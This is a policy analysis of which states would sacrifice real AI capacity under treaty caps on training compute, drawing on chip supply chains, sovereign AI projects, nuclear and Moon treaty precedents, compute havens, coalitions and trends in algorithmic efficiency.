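Military protection is the stronger lever. South Korea and Japan host American troops, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American help against an invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington cite its dependence on Taiwanese chips to make the case for Taiwan's stability. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) discusses whether chokepoints such as ASML's machines deter a war over the island.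 If Taiwan stopped supplying American developers, it would weaken one of the main reasons for the United States to defend it.

The United States and its suppliers depend on each other. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's scale only together with its allies. The suppliers can therefore bargain over conditions such as inspections or a seat in negotiations. But Taiwan is very unlikely to refuse the United States outright, and the other three could do so only at great risk. The delay argument is right about the suppliers' physical capabilities but overestimates their political freedom to use them.

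China has some leverage of its own, which it could use to punish a supplier that joined a refusal. It provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Membership by supply

A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers refuse as a coalition. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying outsiders' AI services, with harsher penalties for more dangerous research. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the coalition. The paper warns that even total economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is close, so the coalition would have to form early.

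The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. GDP and population are poor measures of control over chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan together have only about 7% of world GDP and under 3% of the population. India and the rest of the EU could roughly meet both thresholds without any of these four, but they could not stop TSMC from shipping chips.

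A treaty that classifies states by whether they train large models has a similar gap. Negotiators would spend time securing pledges from countries whose models hardly matter, while ASML and TSMC could legally supply a state that refused to join. The MIRI draft covers chip factories and exports, but the supplier states would at first have no seat on its Executive Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a better model. Its statute reserves board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials". A similar rule for AI would give seats to the countries that make lithography machines, advanced chips and memory.

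Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and Beijing would object to its signing. The IAEA provides a precedent, since its inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

Suppliers would find it much easier to promise conditional sales than a complete halt. TSMC could keep serving customers who allow inspections of their data centres, and ASML could keep supplying chipmakers that report where their AI chips go. If the United States backed the conditions, the suppliers would keep American protection and most of their income.

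### Verdict

Taiwan and the Netherlands fail the cost test for a renunciation pledge at all three caps because neither has a project that the pledge would stop. They also fail the effect test at all three caps while the United States and China continue. If the United States and China both stop, Taiwan passes the effect test at the low and middle caps because it could keep some of the chips it makes. It also passes at the frontier cap once it has a large enough site and a team to use it. The Netherlands would matter much less because it has neither a large cluster nor a frontier team.

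Supply pledges by Taiwan and the Netherlands pass both tests, wherever the cap is set. So do pledges by South Korea and Japan, although Micron could replace some Korean memory and chipmakers could find other sources for some Japanese materials. A refusal by TSMC would slow frontier development soonest, and a refusal by ASML would be the hardest to get around.

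## States with little or nothing to give up

Taiwan and the Netherlands have no large models to renounce, but they could still offer to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. Most other states have neither a training run to cancel nor a product that frontier developers need. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) maintains the best guide to what they do have, an index of sovereign (government-backed) AI projects.

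### The Sovereign AI Index

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it meets three conditions. A government must contribute something to the project, such as money, land or computing time, and a law, contract or similar document must record the commitment. The project must have an explicit national purpose, such as security, economic strength or protecting a language. It must also involve actual chips, models or datasets, so a strategy paper does not count.

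CNAS sets a very low financial threshold for inclusion. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. At the unit cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, $2 million buys about 40 H100-equivalents, which would have to run for two years to reach the low cap. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, private ventures without state support, and projects from before December 2022 that have had no new AI investment since.

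Even with such a generous definition, CNAS found only 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026, not counting the European Union's own. About 40% of the countries had a single project. The ten countries that joined the list in the first half of the year, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, were all lower- or middle-income. Spending is even more concentrated, with the ten largest spenders, led by the UAE and Japan, accounting for about 90% of the disclosed total, according to CNAS. Other countries have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars each.

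The University of Cape Town's project, which is typical of the smaller ones, has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that African universities will share. If the whole grant went on chips and their housing, the centre would have about 84 H100-equivalents. Reaching the low cap would occupy all of them for eleven months, leaving no computing time for the centre's 300 intended users.

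Most countries with model projects adapt open-weight models from abroad. CNAS counts 21 projects that train from scratch, all far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Many of the smaller ones are probably below the low cap, because a model with 10 billion active parameters would need almost 17 trillion training tokens to cross it.

Based on the index, about 125 of the 193 UN members, almost two-thirds, have no project. The index lists 67 countries, including Taiwan, which is not a UN member. Removing Taiwan and adding the United States and China gives 68 members with projects. The true number without one may be somewhat lower than 125, because CNAS can miss projects that governments have not described in English or in sources that are easy to translate. A country without a project may still have a private developer or a foreign-owned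 data centre, but its government has put almost nothing into AI capacity of its own.

AI hardware is distributed with a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia by 2025, compared with eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa, and two in South Asia. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a classification of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with none. A renunciation pledge would not stop the last two groups from doing anything they can do today.

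### Seven borderline states

Canada has the most to lose of the seven. Its main developer is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses. In October 2026 the federal government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports a valuation of C$36 billion, about the same as Mistral's, and a plan to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the funding round could reach C$7 billion. Cohere's Command A, from 2025, has 111 billion parameters and would have crossed the low cap after training on 1.5 trillion tokens, so it almost certainly exceeds that cap. The middle cap would probably stop a larger successor. Canada would give up nothing yet at the frontier cap, since C$4 billion is only about a fifth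 of the capital cost of a 100-day run.

Germany's best-known developer of language models, Aleph Alpha, is becoming part of Cohere. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*), so a pledge by Canada alone could move the training to Germany. Germany also has the JUPITER supercomputer. A research team using a tenth of it could cross the low cap in 12 days but would need four months to reach the middle one. The low cap would therefore restrict German researchers, while the middle cap would mainly affect Cohere.

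In Israel, the low cap would affect AI21 Labs, whose Jamba 1.5 Large has 94 billion active parameters and would have crossed the cap after 1.8 trillion tokens of training. The middle cap would probably not stop anything AI21 is known to be preparing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has offices in Tel Aviv and California. It has rented chips from Google, so a ban on research in Israel would affect it more than a ban on training runs there, much like Google DeepMind's situation in London.

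Russia's largest developers are the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, from late 2025, has about 36 billion active parameters and would have crossed the low cap after training on 4.6 trillion tokens, a modest amount for a recent model. Reaching the middle cap would require ten times as much data, and export controls have made chips scarce. Yandex's three best-known supercomputers have about 3,800 older Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Russia may have many more chips that it has not disclosed, which makes access for inspectors more valuable than the pledge.

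Singapore would give up almost nothing under any cap. Its national language model project builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to CNAS, and adapting an existing model takes little compute. Even the MIRI draft, which limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, would let Singapore train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion more tokens.

Foreign companies rent space in large data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A 100-megawatt site in Johor, like the site OpenAI plans to use in India, could reach the middle cap in days but would need more than a year to reach the frontier cap. If the pledge covered only Malaysian developers, the country would give up almost nothing. If it also covered foreign tenants, some sites might lose business at the low and middle caps.

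Switzerland has trained a larger model than its modest reputation in AI suggests. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is six times the low cap, three times what SK Telecom used for A.X K1, and more than the UAE used for K2-V2. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 chips. By that count, the chips ran at no more than 29% of their top speed. The low cap would rule out a successor of the same size, but the middle cap would allow one, and the team has announced nothing bigger.

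At 40% utilisation and with no other users, the machines in these countries could reach the two lower caps fairly easily, but none could reach the frontier cap within the economic limit of nine months.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time to low cap | Time to middle cap | Time to frontier cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, Poland | 460 | 2 months | 21 months | 170 years |
| Yandex's three machines, Russia | 1,200 | 24 days | 8 months | 66 years |
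| Nvidia's Israel-1 | 2,000 | 14 days | 5 months | 39 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 3 days | 27 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 29 hours | 12 days | 3.3 years |

The low cap is so low that even Poland, which is not usually considered an AI power, could break the pledge in two months using Helios, the supercomputer at its academic computing centre.

### Why perfect compliance would prove little

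If 150 states without large AI projects signed a pledge at the frontier cap, all of them would keep it for years, and supporters could point to an excellent record. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why such a record can mislead. The paper was a response to the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties with very little enforcement and concluded that future treaties would also need little.

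Downs and colleagues object that states choose which treaties to make, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare this to two school orchestras that make equally few mistakes, although one has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals. That orchestra has switched to easier music, and a listener who didn't notice might conclude that rehearsals are useless.

One proposed measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. The cost test measures nearly the same thing for a single state. By this measure, a frontier cap is deep for the United States but has no depth for Paraguay.

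Their model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs shows why deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Each country gains if both cut, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other keeps its word. The victim can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs for a while. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

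Punishment is unnecessary when a pledge requires no sacrifice, because no state gains by breaking it. For the same reason, compliance by 150 small signatories would not show whether the United States or China would keep a promise that cost them hundreds of billions of dollars.

The managerial school is more useful for understanding how small signatories might break the pledge. It attributes most violations to unclear rules and weak administration. A government with a handful of technical staff may not know what a foreign tenant is training in its only large data centre. Threatening that government would achieve little, but lending it inspectors and monitoring equipment could prevent the violation.

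### Free promises about bombs and the Moon

The NPT has about 185 members without nuclear weapons, and most of them never came close to having any. The hardest step in making a bomb is getting the material, by enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries had the capacity to build nuclear weapons at some point between 1939 and 2012. It counted any country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant, even a laboratory-sized one. Ten of the 31 went on to build weapons.

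The other 21 all joined the NPT as non-nuclear states, although Yugoslavia has since broken up and most governments no longer recognise Taiwan as a party. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined, which brings the total to 22, or about 12% of the non-nuclear membership. Fuhrmann's later book uses a stricter standard. According to a review by Lodgaard, ten states without weapons could make enough material for at least one bomb, while another 13 could produce only laboratory quantities. If we count only the ten and South Africa, about 6% of the non-nuclear members gave up an option they could have used soon.

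The remaining states gave up little or nothing when they made their promises, but some of those promises later became a real constraint. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all joined the treaty before they could make a bomb, and all four later worked on the technology in secret. Membership gave inspectors a legal right to look, and in 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. But they missed a large weapons programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. A promise that requires little sacrifice when it is made can therefore lead to early warning, but only if the inspections are good enough. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

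The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a less encouraging case. It forbids states to claim the Moon's resources and commits them to set up an international system for mining once mining becomes feasible. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* listed 17 parties in January 2025, including Austria, Peru and Uruguay. None had landed a spacecraft on the Moon. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and France and India signed but did not ratify.

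Saudi Arabia was a party to the Moon Agreement until it developed ambitions in space. It gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that allows mining. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that no state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* found the move unsurprising given the kingdom's plans for its space industry.

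Pledges from states with little to give up might also help build a norm against training very large models, like the one against testing nuclear bombs. Judging by the Moon Agreement and the NPT, having many signatories is not enough to do this. The Moon Agreement attracted 18 parties in four decades, while the Artemis Accords gained 24 signatories in under three years because the leading space power backed them. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the NPT from the start, and even its nearly universal membership did not persuade India to join. If the leading AI powers signed a training cap, the signatures of a hundred small states could make refusal embarrassing for everyone else. Without the leading powers, those signatures would probably have as little influence as the Moon Agreement.

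### Would developers flee to a haven?

The best reason to collect pledges from states with little or no frontier AI capacity to give up is that a developer barred from training at home might move to a country that had not signed. A poor country with cheap electricity could want to host such a developer.

Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, tests part of this worry with a World Bank model of 85 countries that could sell computing power abroad. Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the cost and costs about the same everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20%. The cheapest producer in the model is Kyrgyzstan, which has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment in data centres, although their costs are average.

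Lokshin attributes this to finance and trust. A local operator that pays lenders and investors ten percentage points more than a big American company does spends about $0.29 more per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. Buyers in rich countries also worry about data protection, unstable rules and political alignment. When Lokshin adds these worries to the model, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to rich countries.

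This is reassuring about ordinary trade, but not about a developer escaping a ban. At the frontier cap, a run takes about 700 million chip-hours, so the higher cost of finance would add about $200 million to a bill of $2.8 billion. A company with nowhere else to train would pay that. It would also care less about data protection, since it could leave with the finished model. It would mainly fear that the government might seize the chips or that suppliers would refuse to send more.

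Those fears matter most for large projects. Few lenders would risk $15 billion on a run at the frontier cap in a country with unreliable courts. A run at the middle cap needs only 5 megawatts. Kyrgyzstan already has that much, though its data centres would first need new chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Because methods keep improving, a determined state can always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. Almost any country could therefore become a haven for runs at the low and middle caps.

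At the frontier cap, the likely havens are countries that investors and Washington already trust. Armenia, for example, has no frontier developer, but Lokshin reports that it is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment. If each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they could complete a frontier-cap run in under eight months. More such sites are coming, since global cloud companies are starting a growing number of projects in Asia and Latin America, according to IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*. These projects all depend on American chips, so the United States could prevent most large havens without a treaty if it wanted to and could stop smuggling.

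The pledges would supplement American export licences with inspections. The licences control where chips go first, but the chips may later move or change owners, as the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggests. A signatory could let inspectors check import records, visit data centres and count chips. A small state can offer this even if it never intended to train AI models.

Negotiators should therefore offer small states chips, cloud credits or money in return for open customs records and regular inspections, which would give the other members information they need. Paying these states to promise not to build a frontier model would mostly buy something that was going to happen anyway.

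### Verdict

The roughly 125 states without a sovereign AI project fail the cost test at all three caps, apart from any that have a private developer or a large foreign tenant. Canada, Germany, Israel, Russia and Switzerland pass at the low cap but fail at the frontier cap. Canada probably passes at the middle cap too, and Germany might if Cohere does its largest runs there. Singapore fails at all three caps. Malaysia also fails at all three unless the pledge covers foreign tenants, in which case it passes at the low and middle caps but not at the frontier cap.

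None of these states passes the effect test at any cap while the United States and China continue. If both stop, Canada, Germany, Israel, Russia and Switzerland pass at the low and middle caps, because their developers or machines could soon exceed those caps. Malaysia and Singapore pass at the same caps as possible hosts. At the frontier cap, renunciation by a state without a large site would not matter by itself, but that state's absence from the membership would matter as soon as someone built a large site there.

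## How many states would pay a price, and whose abstention counts

By pledging renunciation, 13 to 15 states would give something up at the low cap (10^24 FLOP), and two to four would at the frontier cap (10^27 FLOP). In each cell of the table, the first mark is for the cost test and the second is for the effect test if nobody else abstains. A question mark means that the result is close or depends on what the pledge covers. The last column gives the caps at which a state's abstention would matter if the United States and China had both stopped.

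| State | Low cap | Middle cap | Frontier cap | Matters if both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | – |
| China | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | – |
| France | ✓ / ✗ | ✓ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| South Korea | ✓ / ✗ | ✓ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| United Arab Emirates | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ? / ✗ | All three |
| Japan | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| Canada | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
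| India | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| Saudi Arabia | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| Germany | ✓ / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| United Kingdom | ? / ? | ? / ? | ? / ? | Low, middle; frontier if research is covered |
| Israel, Russia, Switzerland | ✓ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| Malaysia | ? / ✗ | ? / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle, as a host |
| Singapore | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle, as a host |
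| Taiwan | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Low, middle |
| Netherlands | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | None |
| About 125 states with no AI project | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✗ | Only as hosts |

### The count at each cap

| Cap | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | United Kingdom, Malaysia | 13–15 |
| Middle | 4 | UAE, Japan, Canada, India, Saudi Arabia, Germany, United Kingdom, Malaysia | 4–12 |
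| Frontier | 2 | UAE, United Kingdom | 2–4 |

Britain may or may not give something up, depending on whether the cap counts reinforcement learning and whether the pledge also covers research. Malaysia would give something up only if the pledge covered foreign tenants, as would the UAE at the frontier cap.

The range for the low cap could be slightly too low. CNAS counts 21 government-backed projects that train models from scratch, and about seven of those models have 70 billion parameters or more. The UAE, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea have probably trained most of the seven, so few states can be missing from the count. A pledge that covered foreign tenants might add some host states, such as Armenia and the Nordic countries.

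The range for the middle cap is wide because several states have enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP but have not announced one. Of these doubtful states, Canada and Japan are the most likely to count, because Canada's Cohere sells large models and Japan is funding a machine that makes little sense for small ones. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are the least likely. Counting half of the eight doubtful states gives a best guess of eight states in total.

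Even if 15 states gave up a real option to build frontier AI, they would make up less than 8% of the UN's members. That share is similar to the nuclear treaty's, where between 6% and 12% of non-nuclear members gave up a real option to build weapons.

The number of states at the frontier cap will rise if the cap stays where it is. France, South Korea and Japan could each be capable of a training run of that size around 2028, which would raise the number to between five and seven. India and Saudi Arabia could follow if their gigawatt sites open and the pledge covers the sites' tenants.

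### Paying without changing anything

At the low cap, 11 to 13 states would have to give something up while changing little or nothing about the frontier, as long as the United States and China continued. Mistral and SK Telecom, for example, would have to give up their largest models, with no noticeable effect on American developers. Lowering the cap adds states that would have to give something up, but none whose abstention matters.

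Taiwan and the Netherlands are the opposite case, because only a promise to withhold chips or chipmaking machines would cost them much or slow anyone down.

If the United States and China both stopped, abstention by 15 other states would matter at the low and middle caps. The level of the cap mostly determines how much a state gives up by abstaining, but the effect of its abstention depends mostly on what the United States and China do. France or South Korea could therefore sign a pledge that takes effect only when both countries have ratified it. Their developers would keep working until then, which is when their abstention would become useful.

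The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has a clause like this, but it requires 44 named states to ratify, whereas an AI agreement would need to name only two. Several of the 44 have never ratified, so the test-ban treaty is still not in force.

### Whether two signatures are enough

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state besides the United States and China is "credibly on a path to independent frontier capability". They are writing about national AI programmes, but their evidence also applies to treaties. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a newcomer also needs know-how that the leading laboratories built up over years. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the two countries. If nobody else can reach the frontier, a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough to stop frontier development, and two governments can negotiate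 and amend a deal much faster than 190.

A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) also focuses on the United States and China. It recommends an agreement among all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by these two countries that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

Other states are far from the frontier partly because it keeps moving, so they could catch up if it stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably overtake both countries in "a couple of years". The large sites planned in France, South Korea and Japan for around 2028 fit that estimate.

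A defender of the two-country deal could reply, probably correctly, that two years is a long time in AI and that the two governments could extend it by blocking chips from reaching anyone who continued. But other countries would then be subject to the agreement's rules without having signed it, and Washington and Beijing would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to help enforce them.

### A coalition that controls the chips

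MIRI argues that an agreement can hold without universal membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new chips or rent the members' chips, and the chips they already had would wear out and become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. They would also refuse to import AI services from non-members, because companies that ignored the rules could otherwise undercut those that followed them.

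Joining would also have to be worthwhile. MIRI proposes giving members computing time for permitted uses and having the large economies pay for much of the monitoring. Small states would otherwise hesitate, because inspections and intelligence work cost them more relative to their economies.

The coalition does not need most countries, but MIRI considers it vital that those with very large numbers of advanced chips join. On present plans, the necessary members are the United States and China, the four main suppliers (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan) and the hosts of the largest planned sites, chiefly the UAE, Saudi Arabia, France and India. Britain and Malaysia would come next. The low cap would require a sacrifice from eight of the ten necessary members, while Taiwan and the Netherlands would mainly lose sales.

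Chips that have already left the factory are the hardest problem for this plan. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small share of the world's chips can be enough for a large unmonitored run. Countries outside the United States and China had about 6.3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and less than 5% of these could together complete a run at the frontier cap in 100 days. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave few records. Some governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, or stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

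MIRI would respond by escalating, from sanctions up to seizing or disabling the hardware. Members could also tighten the training limits immediately if outsiders found better methods. This would probably work against a small country with one large data centre. It is much less convincing against Russia, which has nuclear weapons and may have chips it hasn't disclosed.

### Middle powers going first

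*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* assumes that neither superpower will lead, so it proposes that a coalition of other states restrict trade with any country that continues dangerous research. The best argument for the plan is that the middle powers might need to win over only one superpower. If one joined, the other would be nearly isolated and face pressure from the whole coalition, so each would have reason to fear being the last one outside.

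Washington could try to break up such a coalition by dealing with its members separately. It could start through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that would warn governments against combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording would easily cover a group that withheld chips from American companies.

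Supporters reply that the coalition could set heavy penalties for members that leave. They also expect a government to resist American offers if it believes that superintelligence would end its country's independence or kill its people. Few governments appear to believe this today. After the June order against Anthropic, people abroad worried more about losing access to American models than about what the models could do. The plan therefore depends on more governments coming to believe in the danger, and that belief would also make Washington and Beijing more willing to act.

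### Selling help instead of abstaining

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers bargain for access to American AI. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, probably leaving other countries far behind in wealth and military power. But the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China, so Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should ask for the same commercial terms as American customers and comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could host data centres, invest in the leading developers and keep supplying chips.

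Access to AI could be worth more to a country than a national model. Companies need factories, skilled workers and customers to make money from AI, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition keeps the price of AI low, much of the gain could go to the countries that use it. Forethought advises the middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up. On this view, they would give up little by pledging not to develop it, and the pledge would give them almost no bargaining power, since Washington wants their chips and support.

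A guarantee of access might not last once the United States had superintelligence, because it might no longer depend on allies for Dutch machines or Taiwanese factories. Forethought suggests two ways to make the promise last. Allies could obtain the means to disable American data centres if they lost access, or the United States could build its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them.

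Forethought itself doubts that the second idea would work. To be binding, the restriction would have to survive retraining, new laws and even military action against the data centres, which would mean permanently handing power to an AI. The threat behind the bargain is also weak. It depends on middle powers being willing to sell to China instead, and Washington could block ASML's sales by withholding the American-made light sources.

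A government's choice between abstaining and bargaining depends on which danger it fears more. If the main danger is American dominance, guaranteed access is worth more than a pause. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, bargaining makes things worse, because the allies would be supplying the project that endangers them. Forethought treats a pause as a stopgap that middle powers should demand if they are losing their influence.

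### Combining the chips of several states

A group of states could together carry out a training run that none could manage alone. American companies own many of the 6.3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, so the group would have to start by pooling the computing power that its governments and domestic companies control. The machines and orders below are the main ones with published figures.

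| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| South Korea, government orders | 52,500 |
| India, IndiaAI pool | 38,000 |
| France, Mistral's main site | 34,500 |
| Germany, JUPITER | 24,000 |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 and SoftBank's first platform | 16,100 |
| Switzerland, Alps | 10,800 |
| UAE, Abu Dhabi government cloud | 10,000 |
| United Kingdom, Isambard-AI | 5,400 |
| Total | 191,300 |

These chips could in theory reach the frontier cap in about five months if they were used for nothing else. The French, German, Japanese and South Korean chips alone would take seven and a half months. If all eight countries set aside a quarter of their chips, the run would take 20 months, longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers economic.

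The distance between the sites would slow training further, except in reinforcement learning, where each site can work largely on its own. Barnett lists better distributed training methods among the developments that would make a ban harder to enforce, because a developer could combine clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

By mid-2028 a pool could be much larger. The first phase of the EU's seven gigafactories, Japan's machine for Noetra, and South Korea's frontier project and existing government orders would total 420,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents. Together they could do 1.5 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, well above the frontier cap. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, those runs will be about fifteen times the cap by then, and the pool's best run would be 10 to 14% as large.

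Money is a tighter limit than chips. Brookings thinks a credible joint effort in industrial AI and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds could plausibly provide tens of billions.

European states already share supercomputers through the EU's supercomputing agency, and 18 member states have agreed to jointly buy computing time in the gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski also mention a supercomputer established in India in 2026 with Emirati money and American chips. None of these projects is a joint attempt to build a frontier model.

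Brookings proposes a closer partnership, starting with Noetra's work on robots, and draws a lesson from two earlier European projects. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, which was supposed to create a European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and nobody in charge of a product. The gigafactories will have buildings and paying customers but still lack a joint developer to use them.

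A count of states would be less informative if states pooled their money. Renting the computing for a run at the middle cap costs about $28 million, so the 18 EU buyers would each pay $1.6 million if they split it equally. A ban on that run would add many of them to the count of states that give something up, although each would give up very little. At the frontier cap, each share would be about $156 million, which is a serious sum for a small country.

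Joint projects also create a gap in any pledge that covers only a state's own territory. The UAE could sign such a pledge and still finance a large training run in India. A rule against funding or assisting such runs abroad, like the one MIRI proposes, would close the gap.

### When the same ability gets cheaper

Woodward and Rogoyski use a common estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. A tenfold fall takes 3.32 halvings, because 2^3.32 ≈ 10:

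3.32 × 8 months ≈ 27 months

The estimate is getting old. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The MIRI study looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of ability, it measured how fast the computing needed to reach that level fell, using only models that needed less than any before them. The requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the study combined the levels.

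Other recent estimates differ widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold a year, close to the old rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400, and calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

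The lowest recent estimate of how fast training efficiency improves comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the low cap, and they did not test post-training.

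The most reasonable central estimate for counting states is that the compute needed to match an existing model falls tenfold a year, because a state trying to match one can use every available shortcut, including post-training and distillation from stronger models. The table shows how long it would take before a developer could use a smaller training run to match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today.

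| Yearly fall in computing needed | To 10^26 FLOP | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 43 months | 86 months | 129 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

If a treaty banned any new model as capable as the best of 2026, however little computing it took to train, it would affect more states as the computing required fell. After a tenfold fall, Mistral's main site could train such a model in under three months and Switzerland's Alps in about nine. After a hundredfold fall, Isambard-AI could do it in 53 days, and after a thousandfold fall, Poland's Helios could do it in two months. The number of states that would sacrifice something by abstaining would rise from the 2 to 4 at today's frontier cap towards the 4 to 12 at the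 middle cap, and then towards the 13 to 15 at the low cap. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, this would take about three years.

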